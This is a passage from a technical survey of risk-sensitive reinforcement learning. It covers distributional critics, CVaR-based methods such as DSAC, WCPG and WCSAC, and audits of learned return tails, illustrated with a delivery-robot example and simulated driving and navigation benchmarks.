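| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

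In the Button task, the constrained agent earned almost 90 per cent less reward than the PPO baseline, while in Push the constraint seems to have helped. The baseline had no constraint, so these figures do not distinguish the effect of CVaR from that of an ordinary limit on average violations. In separate tests on simulated walking robots, the learned threshold settled at the intended quantile of the robot's speed.

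Training took 5 to 18 million steps, and Lee and colleagues had to tune the step sizes for the threshold and the multiplier. At 20 control steps per second, 18 million steps would take a physical robot 250 hours, and the constraint would offer little protection until the policy had learned to satisfy it.

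## Critics that learn the distribution of returns

Off-policy methods can collect much less new data by reusing stored steps, but an ordinary critic predicts only the expected return. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of returns for each state and action, from which an algorithm can calculate CVaR. Every stored step helps train the critic, including steps from episodes that ended well.

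### The distributional Bellman update

Let Z(s, a) be the random return that follows action a in state s. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning algorithm on the equation

Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s', a'),

which means that the two sides have the same distribution. To apply it, the algorithm takes the predicted distribution for the next state and action, shrinks it by the discount factor γ and shifts it by the reward r. Over many samples, the results for different next states blend in proportion to their probabilities.

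Suppose the delivery robot drives both legs of its trip and always takes the ramp. At the junction, the remaining return is 13 with probability 0.95 and -40 with probability 0.05. The first leg adds 20 to the return if it is on time, which has probability 0.9, and nothing if it is late. The return for the whole trip is therefore 33, 13, -20 or -40, with probabilities 0.855, 0.095, 0.045 and 0.005.

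For a fixed policy, each update shrinks the largest error, measured by Wasserstein distance, by at least the factor γ. In its simplest form, this distance is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. When the policy changes during learning, only the means are sure to converge quickly. Suppose one action always returns 0 and another returns 1 or -1 with equal probability. Both have mean 0, and Bellemare and colleagues show that some tie-breaking rules can make the predicted distribution alternate between the two return distributions forever. The mean stays at 0, but CVaR at α = 0.5 switches between 0 and -1.

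### Bins, quantiles and a learned quantile function

A network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm must use a simpler form. Some methods for simulated driving use a Gaussian, but the three best-known algorithms allow more complicated shapes. All three extend DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network and learned to play Atari video games.

C51, from Bellemare and colleagues' paper, fixes 51 evenly spaced returns and learns a probability for each. After a Bellman update, the outcomes rarely land on these points, so the algorithm splits each outcome's probability between the two nearest points. With points every 2 units from -50 to 50, half the probability of the ramp's return of 13 goes to 12 and half to 14. The mean stays at 10.35, but CVaR at α = 0.1 changes from -13.5 to -14.

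The range of the points can cause a much larger error. Bellemare and colleagues used -10 to 10 for Atari. On that range, crashes worth -40 and -40,000 would both count as -10. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) later proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that sample-based algorithms of this type converge, but convergence does not help if the designer sets the range too narrow.

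*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. For each action, the network has N outputs, each with probability 1/N, that estimate the quantiles at levels 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on. QR-DQN needs no preset range of returns, but a crash with a probability below 1/(2N) is missing from its output even after perfect training. That limit is 0.25 per cent with the 200 quantiles used for Atari and 2.5 per cent with 20 quantiles.

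IQN takes the level τ as an input and outputs the quantile at that level. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) trained it at new random levels in every update and found that eight levels for the prediction and eight for the target gave most of the benefit. IQN has no fixed lowest level, and a cautious agent can draw all its samples from the lower tail.

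In the basic method, a predicted quantile at a higher level can fall below one at a lower level. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes later variants that force the quantiles into order, and a hybrid that also learns expectiles, which are similar to quantiles but are based on squared errors.

### One quantile update

For a target return z, the estimate θ at level τ changes as follows:

- If z is below θ, θ falls by (1 - τ) times the step size.
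- Otherwise, θ rises by τ times the step size.

The estimate settles where a fraction τ of the targets lie below it. (The QR-DQN paper swaps the two weights in its prose, but its formulas are correct.)

Suppose a critic has 20 quantiles, all its estimates for the ramp start at 10, and the step size is 1. The table shows three of the estimates after one crossing.

| Level τ | Start | After a successful crossing (13) | After a crash (-40) |
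|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 10 | 10.025 | 9.025 |
| 0.525 | 10 | 10.525 | 9.525 |
| 0.975 | 10 | 10.975 | 9.975 |

A crash worth -40,000 would have moved the estimates by the same amounts, so the critic needs many small steps to learn how bad a crash is. At the lowest level, successes raise the estimate slightly and crashes lower it by much more, for an average fall of 0.025 per crossing. The estimate therefore takes about 2,000 crossings, including about 100 crashes, to fall from 10 to -40. The estimate at level 0.525 needs only about six crossings to reach 13. A larger step size would speed up both but make the estimates noisier.

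On the first leg of the trip, each of the 20 targets is the reward plus one of the discounted quantiles predicted at the junction. The algorithm compares each of its 20 estimates with each target, for 400 comparisons per stored step. In practice, QR-DQN also smooths the loss for small errors.

### Reading a risk measure from the critic

CVaR is the average of the lowest fraction α of the quantiles. With 20 quantiles and α = 0.1, a well-trained critic averages the lowest two estimates for the ramp, -40 and 13, and gets the correct -13.5. With ten quantiles, it would have only one estimate in the tail, at level 0.05. Exactly 5 per cent of crossings are crashes, so any value from -40 to 13 fits that level equally well, and the CVaR estimate could be any value in that range.

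With IQN, the algorithm draws τ at random between 0 and 1, computes the quantile at level ατ, and averages the results over many draws. Replacing ατ with another increasing function of τ gives other distortion risk measures. In the table, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Measure | Level to ask for | Weight on a crash | Value of the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
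| Mean | τ | 0.050 | 10.35 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.1τ | 0.500 | -13.50 |
| Wang, -0.75 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) - 0.75) | 0.185 | 3.17 |
| Power, -2 | 1 - (1 - τ)^(1/3) | 0.143 | 5.44 |
| Cumulative probability weighting, 0.71 | τ^0.71 / (τ^0.71 + (1 - τ)^0.71)^(1/0.71) | 0.016 | 12.15 |

The tarmac is worth 10 under every measure. The ramp is worth less than that under the three cautious measures, so an agent using any of them chooses the tarmac, while an agent using either of the other two chooses the ramp. CVaR averages only the worst tenth of outcomes, while the Wang and power measures still give good outcomes some weight. The power measure in the table equals the expected worst result of three independent crossings.

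Cumulative probability weighting comes from research on how people judge gambles, and it normally gives rare events more weight than their probability. Applying it directly to cumulative probabilities would raise the crash's weight from 0.05 to about 0.106. IQN instead applies the same function to the quantile levels it samples, which gives crashes less weight than their probability.

Dabney and colleagues tried several of these measures on six Atari games. Risk-averse policies scored higher than the risk-neutral one in two games, but CVaR at α = 0.1 scored somewhat lower in two others. These were average scores, so they don't show whether the worst episodes improved. The paper suggests that the risk-averse policies may have done better because they kept the player alive longer.

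### Distributional critics in actor-critic methods

DQN and its descendants compare a short list of actions. Robots usually have continuous actions, such as motor torques, so they need an actor to propose one. DSAC (distributional soft actor-critic), which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this off-policy:

1. Draw a batch of stored steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.
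2. Let the current policy choose an action in the next state, and use the critic's quantiles there to form the targets.
3. Move the critic's estimates towards the targets with the quantile update.
4. Change the policy so that it chooses actions whose predicted distributions have a better CVaR, or a better value under another risk measure.

The current policy chooses the next action in step 2, so a stored crash stays useful after the policy has changed. "Soft" refers to a bonus for random behaviour, which keeps the policy exploring. The bonus is also added to the targets, so the critic predicts the tail of reward plus bonus.

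The best risk level for DSAC depends on the task. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) compared α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on two simulated walking robots whose mass and friction varied between episodes. The most cautious setting did best of the three on the four-legged robot and worst on the one-legged hopper.

Distributional PPO is the on-policy counterpart. Ordinary PPO judges an action by its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic's prediction. The distributional version trains the critic to predict quantiles of the return from each state, using the current batch. In its simplest form, it then puts a risk measure ρ in place of the expected return:

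advantage = r + γρ(Z(s')) - ρ(Z(s)).

The rest of PPO stays the same. This advantage can miss the risk of the action itself. If the delivery robot crosses the ramp in a single step, the trip ends and no uncertain return remains. The average advantage is 10.35 - ρ(Z(s)) for the ramp and 10 - ρ(Z(s)) for the tarmac, so PPO learns to take the ramp however risk-averse ρ is. If crossing takes many steps, the first step leads to a state on the ramp with a CVaR of -13.5, so PPO learns to avoid the ramp.

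PPO usually blends this one-step advantage with estimates over more steps. When all the weight is on the longest estimate, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus ρ(Z(s)). Subtracting ρ(Z(s)) does not change the average gradient because it depends only on the state, so the method is then risk-neutral. An engineer who adjusts the blend to reduce noise may therefore also change how cautious the robot is.

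### Choosing the best CVaR in each state

DSAC and the risk-sensitive version of IQN choose each action by the CVaR of the return from the current state onward. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, Lim and Malik (2022) proved that this rule need not optimise either static or dynamic CVaR.

Their counterexamples work like the following two cases, in which a robot earns 1 for delivering a parcel, each attempt fails with probability 0.3, and α = 0.2. In the first case, a robot that has failed once can try again or give up for a guaranteed 0.05. The CVaR of a second attempt is 0, so a robot following the rule gives up. Measured from the start, this policy has a static CVaR of 0.05. A robot that always tries again fails twice with a probability of only 0.09, and its static CVaR is 0.55.

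Suppose the robot must choose at the start between two attempts and a guaranteed return of 0.05. Under the rule, it chooses the attempts because their CVaR is 0.55. Dynamic CVaR first replaces the second attempt with its CVaR, which is 0. This makes the whole plan worth 0, so the best policy under dynamic CVaR takes the guaranteed 0.05.

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection with a starker example. In each of two steps, the agent either loses 5 for certain or gambles, gaining 100 with probability 0.9 and losing 10 otherwise. At α = 0.1, an agent following the rule refuses both gambles and loses 10 in total, whereas gambling twice has a CVaR of 79 (the paper misprints it as 7.9). To remedy this, Zhou and colleagues give the critic and the policy the whole history of the episode.

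Lim and Malik's repair needs less memory. The agent starts with the action that has the best CVaR and sets a threshold at that action's VaR. After every reward, it updates the threshold as in Bäuerle and Ott's method and chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the new threshold. The critic already predicts the full distribution, so the agent can calculate this shortfall for any threshold. In the first parcel example, the threshold is still 1 after a failure. The expected shortfall is 0.3 for trying again and 0.95 for giving up, so the robot tries again.

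The critic still stores only one distribution per state and action, although the true distribution may also depend on the threshold. Lim and Malik therefore prove only that the right answer is a fixed point of their update under certain conditions, one of which is that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, and they leave open whether the update converges. They also warn that thresholds stored with old data may no longer suit a policy that has changed a lot.

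In experiments, the repaired rule beat the original on a toy task and on deciding when to exercise stock options. The options agents trained on simulated prices and were tested on real ones from 2016 to 2019, and the gap was largest at low α. On the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25 and three training runs, the agent using the original rule had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the risk-neutral agent. The repaired rule had the best CVaR overall.

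### Static spectral risk measures

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, extend the static approach to a wider family. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles,

SRM = ∫ φ(u) × (quantile of the return at level u) du,

where u runs from 0 to 1 and the weights φ(u) add up to 1 and never increase with u. Worse outcomes therefore always count at least as much as better ones. CVaR has φ(u) = 1/α up to α and zero above it. The power measure in the table has φ(u) = 3(1 - u)², and the cautious Wang measure is also spectral.

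Every such measure is a mixture of CVaRs, so the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula extends to it, with a concave function h of the return taking the place of the single threshold. For half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1, and a threshold of 13,

h(R) = 0.5R + 0.5 × (13 - (13 - R)⁺/0.1).

A successful crossing scores 13 and a crash scores -278.5. Their weighted average is -1.575, which is the value of this measure for the ramp.

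Moghimi and Ku's method has two loops. The inner loop keeps h fixed and improves the policy with an actor-critic algorithm. The outer loop recalculates h from the quantiles of the current returns. Moghimi and Ku prove convergence for finite sets of states and actions, and report that the method consistently beat earlier risk-sensitive ones, both when collecting new data and when learning from a fixed dataset. The fixed-dataset versions are particularly relevant to robots because they can learn from recorded driving without new crashes.

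Alternating between two loops can still get stuck, for the same reason return capping can. If the delivery robot always takes the ramp, the outer loop for plain CVaR at α = 0.1 sets the threshold at 13, and the ramp still scores better than the tarmac at that threshold.

### Testing the learned tail

All these methods rely on the critic to estimate the tail of the return distribution roughly correctly. The early Atari results are weak evidence that it does, because the agents chose actions by the mean return alone. C51 raised the median score across 57 games from 79 to 178 per cent of the human level, and IQN reached 218 per cent.

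In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) directly tested the return distributions learned by 33 agents. The agents were trained with QR-DQN, C51 or IQN on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. For each state, Prasad compared the two actions with the highest predicted means. If one action has the higher quantile at every level, it is better under every sensible risk measure. If the quantiles cross, the critic predicts a trade-off between risk and reward. Prasad measured the size of this trade-off as the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions minus the difference in their means. For the ramp and the tarmac, it is 5.35 - 0.35 = 5.

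Prasad then restarted the simulator from each saved state 2,000 times per action and compared the actual returns with the prediction. The test used 49 states from each agent, ranging from the largest predicted trade-offs to the smallest. The table shows how often predictions in the top 2 per cent of each agent's ranking were significantly too big.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
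| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After correction for multiple tests, the simulations did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. For QR-DQN, shuffling the predictions among each agent's states gave almost the same failure rate, 81 per cent against 79. In some Breakout states, the player had already lost the ball and all 2,000 continuations had the same return, yet the critic predicted two distributions that crossed.

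The lack of confirmations is partly due to the choice of games. Prasad notes that chance in MinAtar does not create real trade-offs of the size the critics commonly predicted, so the audit mainly found false alarms. In a control task with real gambles, the same audit confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs, and the critic's CVaR picked the safer action at least 99 per cent of the time. But those gambles were fair coin tosses in a ten-step corridor, and the agent could observe their sizes. Neither test covers a rare crash at the end of a long trip, which is much harder to learn.

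Prasad also checked whether CVaR at α = 0.1 picked the safer action in the states with the largest predicted trade-offs. With QR-DQN in Breakout, it did so 81 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent when choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, CVaR picked the safer action only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the mean. Each comparison used only about 30 states, but the results give little reason to trust the critic's CVaR in a new task without testing it.

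Training QR-DQN to maximise CVaR at α = 0.25 still left 88 to 98 per cent of its largest predictions too big. Averaging five critics helped somewhat in Breakout and Asterix. Rescaling the predictions made them pass the audit, but only by shrinking them until they no longer identified any real trade-offs. The same network could fit the true distributions when Prasad trained it on them directly, which suggests that the errors come from learning from the critic's own predictions while the policy keeps changing.

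Engineers running a similar check can get misleading results if they mishandle randomness. Prasad's first audit copied the random number generator along with the simulator's state, so every restart replayed the same future and all the predicted risk looked false. A second version used only 200 restarts per action, and its fixed threshold "confirmed" two thirds of the predictions, all because of sampling noise.

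### Why rare events are hardest to learn

Even with a perfect learning rule, a critic needs enough examples of rare outcomes to estimate CVaR accurately. Suppose the ramp causes a crash once in 1,000 crossings and α = 0.01. The true CVaR is 7.7. In 10,000 crossings the robot will crash about ten times, give or take three, so an estimate of CVaR from that data could easily fall between 6.1 and 9.3. An estimate of the mean from the same crossings would be accurate to within about 0.02.

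The shortage of data about failures gets worse as the policy improves. Schubert and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for failures learns to avoid them, so it gathers less data about the states around them. If the store keeps only recent steps, it also loses old crashes. A robot that underestimates the danger of the ramp keeps crossing it, and new crashes correct the critic, but one that overestimates the danger stays on the tarmac and collects no evidence that it was wrong.

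Schubert and colleagues lower α in unfamiliar states. They train one network to imitate a second, randomly initialised network, and treat a large error as a sign that the state is new. On the four-legged robot, the method earned at least 14 per cent more reward than any fixed risk level, but on the hopper it only matched the best fixed level. It would also make the robot cautious in a new place that was safe, because it treats novelty as a sign of danger.

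Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, estimate the tail of the safety costs separately from the rewards. They record the costs of safety violations, fit a smooth distribution to them, and add a penalty based on its CVaR to the critic's loss. This keeps ordinary rewards from masking rare violations, but the robot still has to commit some violations before it can estimate their cost. In simulation, their wheeled robot reached its goal more often and had fewer collisions than robots trained with risk-neutral methods.

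## CVaR training against chance events in simulated driving

A critic that learns many quantiles needs data from many crashes to estimate the lowest quantiles correctly. A simpler approach assumes a shape for the distribution of returns and learns only its mean and variance. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2020) assumed a Gaussian to train simulated cars. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of estimate as a safety limit.

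Tang and colleagues trained their method, WCPG, on an unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic without a signal to stop it, and on a highway merge. The simulator randomly sets whether other drivers yield to the learner's car, ignore it or accelerate. Because of this aleatoric uncertainty, a gap that is wide enough if a driver yields can lead to a crash if that driver accelerates.

### A critic with two outputs

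For each state s and action a, the critic predicts the mean Q and the variance V of the return. The mean follows the ordinary Bellman equation. The variance has a recursion of its own, given here in a form that also allows for random rewards:

V(s, a) = E[r² + 2γrQ' + γ²(V' + Q'²)] - Q(s, a)².

The primes mark the critic's predictions for the next state and action. The expected value is the mean of the squared return, and subtracting the square of the mean return gives the variance.

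Suppose the delivery robot drives both legs and always takes the ramp. At the junction, the remaining return has mean Q' = 10.35 and variance V' of about 133.4. The first leg earns 20 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. For the whole trip, the mean squared return is about 973.2 and the squared mean is 28.35² = 803.7, so the variance is about 169.4. This equals the variance from the first leg, 36, plus the 133.4 from the ramp.

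The variance target is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to errors in the mean. If the critic estimates Q as 31.35 instead of 28.35 but is correct about the junction, the target falls to about -9.7, which is impossible for a variance. Off-policy critics tend to overestimate, and here an overestimated action looks both more rewarding and less risky.

The critic learns by reducing the 2-Wasserstein distance between its prediction and the target. For two Gaussians, the square of this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

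Tang and colleagues train on past steps from a replay buffer, so WCPG is an off-policy method. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) describes it as off-policy. Stachowicz and Levine, however, group it with work that showed "risk-sensitive training in simulation with on-policy methods". WCPG was trained in simulation, but "on-policy" is incorrect. The title of the WCPG paper may have contributed to the mistake, since most algorithms called policy gradients are on-policy.

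WCPG's actor takes α as an input along with the state, so an operator can make the same network drive more cautiously or more boldly by changing α, without retraining. The actor chooses actions by the CVaR of the return still to come, a rule that Lim and Malik later proved need not optimise either static or dynamic CVaR. WCPG's theorem on the policy's gradient also assumes deterministic transitions, although the method is meant for traffic that behaves randomly.

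### The Gaussian formula and its misprint

If the return is Gaussian with mean Q and standard deviation σ, then

CVaR = Q - σ × φ(z)/α,

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the standard normal quantile at level α. The worst fraction α of a standard normal variable lies below z and has an average of -φ(z)/α, and the formula rescales this to the return.

The preprint *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) gives the coefficient as φ(α)/Φ(α) in both the main text and the appendix, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function. The correct coefficient is φ(z)/Φ(z), where Φ(z) = α, so the printed version seems to have α in place of z. As printed, the formula gives the Gaussian coefficient for the level Φ(α) instead of α.

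| α | Standard coefficient | Printed coefficient | Level the printed coefficient fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

The printed formula is never more cautious than an average over the worst half of outcomes. It is also never risk-neutral, even at α = 1, where it should be. At that setting it values the ramp at 7.0 instead of its mean of 10.35, so the robot takes the tarmac.

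Later papers differ on the formula. Yang and colleagues use the standard coefficient and do not comment on the earlier version. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, restates their formula with a new misprint, φ(Φ(α))/α. At α = 0.1 this gives 3.45, nearly twice the correct value.

The original misprint may have affected a comparison by Armengol Urpí and colleagues. Their simulated car loses 10 points per time step until it reaches a goal. Above a speed of 1, it also has a 20 per cent chance per step of losing another 25. With α = 0.1, the car trained with WCPG drove fast, and its mean was 79.8 and its CVaR 15.8. The car trained with a quantile-critic method stayed below that speed, and its mean and CVaR were both 48.0. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute the fast driving to WCPG's Gaussian assumption, which they say made it underestimate the variance.

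But a Gaussian with the right variance would have been accurate enough. The fast policy spends 13 steps above the limit, so its penalties have a standard deviation of 25 × √(13 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 36. Ignoring discounting, the standard formula gives a CVaR of about 16.5, close to the measured 15.8 and far below 48. With the printed coefficient, the result is about 53, so the fast policy is chosen. The misprint would therefore explain the failure, although a critic that had learned only half the true standard deviation would have led to the same choice.

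The same paper adapted WCPG to learn from fixed datasets of simulated walking and running robots, where it also did badly. On one dataset from a one-legged hopper, WCPG had a CVaR of -87 and a mean return of 69, against 1,416 and 1,482 for the paper's own method. Armengol Urpí and colleagues again suggest that the returns may not have been Gaussian. But with a mean that low, the policy had probably failed to learn the task, which an error in the tail of the return distribution does not easily explain.

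### Collisions and completed manoeuvres

Tang and colleagues tested their policies in traffic that was faster and denser than in training, and also in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They conclude that the risk-averse policies generalise significantly better than other reinforcement learning approaches. An advantage is plausible because CVaR gives some protection when crashes become more likely than in training. The results on the altered highway merge are less favourable once success rates are included.

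At α = 0.02, the car almost never collided, but it completed the merge in only 1 to 7 per cent of trials. At α = 0.6, it succeeded in roughly 70 to 94 per cent. The risk-neutral baseline, DDPG (an off-policy actor-critic method), succeeded in 95 to 99 per cent and collided in 1 to 5 per cent.

A collision rate of 1 to 5 per cent would be intolerable on a road, but the near-zero rate at α = 0.02 is weak evidence of better driving, because a car that never leaves the slip road has no collisions either. The paper describes its method as "keeping the success rate high", which does not fit the most cautious setting of this task. Showing that CVaR had improved the driving would require a policy with fewer collisions than DDPG at a similar success rate.

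The steep fall in success between α = 0.6 and α = 0.02 is also a hint that the training code used the standard coefficient rather than the printed one. Suppose the reward is 1 for a merge, −1 for a crash and 0 for waiting. With the standard coefficient, a Gaussian critic scores merging above waiting at crash risks of up to 23 per cent when α = 0.6, but only up to 3.8 per cent when α = 0.02. With the printed coefficient, these limits are 29 and 19 per cent, so the two settings should behave much more alike. The actual rewards and traffic were more complicated than in this example.

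### Raising the crash penalty instead

To avoid crashes, an engineer could keep the risk-neutral objective and penalize crashes more heavily. In theory this works for the delivery robot, because the ramp no longer has the higher average return once the return for a crash is lowered from -40 to below -47.

A larger crash penalty can make the mean return equal CVaR exactly. At α = 0.1, the ramp's CVaR is -13.5, and its mean would also be -13.5 if a crash returned 530 less than a normal trip instead of 53 less. Dividing the shortfall by α produces this match if all the other trips have the same return and the crash probability is at most α. Above that probability, CVaR stays at -40, while the mean with the larger penalty keeps falling as crashes become more common. The larger penalty would therefore help a learner that starts with a reckless policy, because the mean still has a gradient where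 the CVaR gradient vanishes.

Tang and colleagues tried raising the crash penalty to 1,000, but report that this did not produce the caution they wanted. They give no figures, so it is hard to tell how badly it failed or whether a different penalty would have worked.

Large crash penalties may be hard to learn from. If a crash on the ramp returns -1,000, the standard deviation of the return rises from about 12 to 221, while the difference in return between crossing the ramp successfully and taking the tarmac is still only 3. A critic has to detect that small difference in much noisier data. WCPG leaves the rewards at their original scale and adds caution afterwards, when it multiplies the learned standard deviation by the coefficient.

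The crash penalty is fixed during training, but an operator can change WCPG's α afterward. The penalty also applies only to events the designer thought to include, whereas CVaR responds to anything that lowers the return. Stachowicz and Levine add that larger penalties can make a learner sensitive to aleatoric risk but not to epistemic risk. The same is true of WCPG, which learns its variance from the same data.

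### A Gaussian CVaR as a safety limit

WCSAC avoids having to price a crash in units of reward. It records safety costs separately, for example one point for each step in a hazardous area, and tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the CVaR of the total cost below a limit d. Lower costs are better, so the bad tail is now the upper one and the Gaussian formula has a plus sign:

CVaR of cost = mean + standard deviation × φ(z)/α.

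Yang and colleagues use a two-step task to illustrate why limiting the average cost is not enough. Each move earns one point of reward and incurs one point of cost. An average limit of 1.95 allows a policy that incurs a cost of 2 in 81 per cent of episodes.

WCSAC extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. One set of critics estimates the reward, and a separate safety critic estimates the mean and variance of the cost. The actor maximises the estimated reward minus a safety weight times the CVaR of the cost. The weight adjusts in response to the estimated CVaR during training, like the Lagrange multiplier in Chow and Ghavamzadeh's method.

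The first experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. The robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazardous area, with a cost limit of 15 per episode. The table gives the results of 300 test runs from three training runs per method.

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR of cost at α = 0.1 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC, limit on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
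| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | -0.43 |

The limit on mean cost worked as intended, but the worst tenth of episodes had a far higher cost than with no limit. Nearly all the remaining cost fell in that tenth. Only WCSAC at α = 0.1 kept the average cost of the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return in the table.

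Some of the other differences may be due to chance. At α = 0.9, WCSAC adds only about 0.2 standard deviations to the mean cost, so its constraint is almost the same as a limit on the mean. Yet its mean cost was less than a third of that of the version with that limit, and its return was twice as high. Three training runs are too few to tell how much of this gap came from the method.

The safety critic predicts discounted costs, so the limit on total cost must be converted to a discounted limit. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, do this by assuming that costs are spread evenly over the episode, which they concede is not strictly correct. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 15 over 1,000 steps becomes a discounted limit of 1.5. But hazardous steps often come in clusters. Fifteen in a row have a discounted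 cost of about 14 if they start immediately and about 0.7 if they start 300 steps later, so the same total cost can exceed the limit in one state but not in another.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) identifies another weakness of WCSAC, which adjusts its safety weight using the critic's own estimate of risk. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the weight stays too low and the policy keeps violating the constraint. Yang and colleagues had seen something similar in two harder Safety Gym tasks, where the Gaussian version's safety weight soon settled at a small value although the policy was still unsafe.

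A learner under a risk-averse constraint may also explore too little to find high rewards, so *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a separate exploration policy to WCSAC.

Researchers still use the Gaussian version as a baseline. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) ran it at α = 0.1 with a fixed safety weight of 5, so the critic no longer affects the weight. The tests covered four simulated walking and running tasks with a cost limit of 25. Every training run satisfied the CVaR limit in HalfCheetah and Ant, but at least one run exceeded it in each of the other two tasks.

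*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared WCSAC with a method that enforces its constraint by penalizing the reward. In most of the environments, which included a highway task, the penalty method had similar costs and higher scores. The penalty method also had a CVaR constraint, so the results don't cleanly compare penalties with risk measures. WCSAC was also almost risk-neutral in the Safety Gym comparison, because it ran at α = 0.9. The paper attributes the higher scores to a pair of reward critics and an entropy bonus, but WCSAC has both too.

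### When a rare crash makes a second peak

Criticism of the Gaussian assumption began soon after WCPG appeared, with *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Stachowicz and Levine explain why the assumption matters for robots. When a trip either goes normally or ends in failure, the returns tend to have two peaks, a large one for normal trips and a much smaller one at far lower returns for failures. A Gaussian has only one peak, so it has to cover both with one wide curve.

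For the ramp, that curve has a mean of 10.35 and a standard deviation of 11.55. It gives returns above 13 a probability of about 41 per cent, although no trip ever earns more than 13. Its CVaR can be wrong in either direction:

| α | Exact CVaR of the ramp | Gaussian CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | -13.5 | -9.9 |
| 0.05 | -40 | -13.5 |

At α = 0.5, the Gaussian estimate is too pessimistic because it spreads the effect of the crashes over many ordinary trips. At α = 0.05, it misses more than half of the loss. The error grows as crashes become rarer if α shrinks too. If the ramp causes a crash once in 1,000 crossings, the true CVaR of the worst thousandth of outcomes is -40, but the Gaussian estimate is 7.3.

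A Gaussian can therefore rank policies correctly at one risk level and badly at another. With two possible returns and α = 0.1, it overestimates the CVaR of the return when the worse return has a probability between about 3.7 and 24.5 per cent, and underestimates it outside that range. An engineer who doesn't know how often the robot will crash can't tell which error to expect.

The closed formula also penalizes unusually high returns, as variance does. Policy C from the background section never does worse than the tarmac, but at α = 0.1 its Gaussian CVaR is -7.6, compared with 10 for the tarmac. The exact CVaR of both policies is 10.

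Yang and colleagues used a simple spy game to test the effect of a second peak in the cost distribution. On each mission, the spy chooses how bold to be. Bolder missions bring in more information (the reward) but leave more traces (the cost). In one version, every spy carries out 100 missions, and the distribution of total cost is close to Gaussian. In the other, a spy retires after five missions unless the average reward exceeds 0.15, so the distribution has two peaks.

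The Gaussian critic and one based on IQN, which learns quantiles, both kept the CVaR of the cost below the limit at α = 0.1 in the first version of the game. In the second version, only the IQN critic did. The Gaussian critic stayed below the limit there for α between 0.7 and 1. At lower, more cautious values, where an accurate tail matters most, the Gaussian assumption failed and the critic exceeded the limit by more as α fell.

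Results on the harder Safety Gym tasks are less clear-cut. In PointGoal, a simple robot navigates around hazards. In CarButton, a simulated car has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving objects. Both tasks had a cost limit of 25, and each method had ten training runs. The limit applies to the mean cost over all episodes at α = 1 and over the worst half of episodes at α = 0.5, and the table shows the corresponding mean for each method.

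| Critic | α | PointGoal, cost | PointGoal, return | CarButton, cost | CarButton, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 40.39 | 23.08 | 65.03 | 11.45 |
| Quantile | 1 | 23.41 | 15.46 | 24.02 | 1.40 |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 38.29 | 19.50 | 62.97 | 7.06 |
| Quantile | 0.5 | 22.60 | 9.23 | 20.13 | 0.64 |

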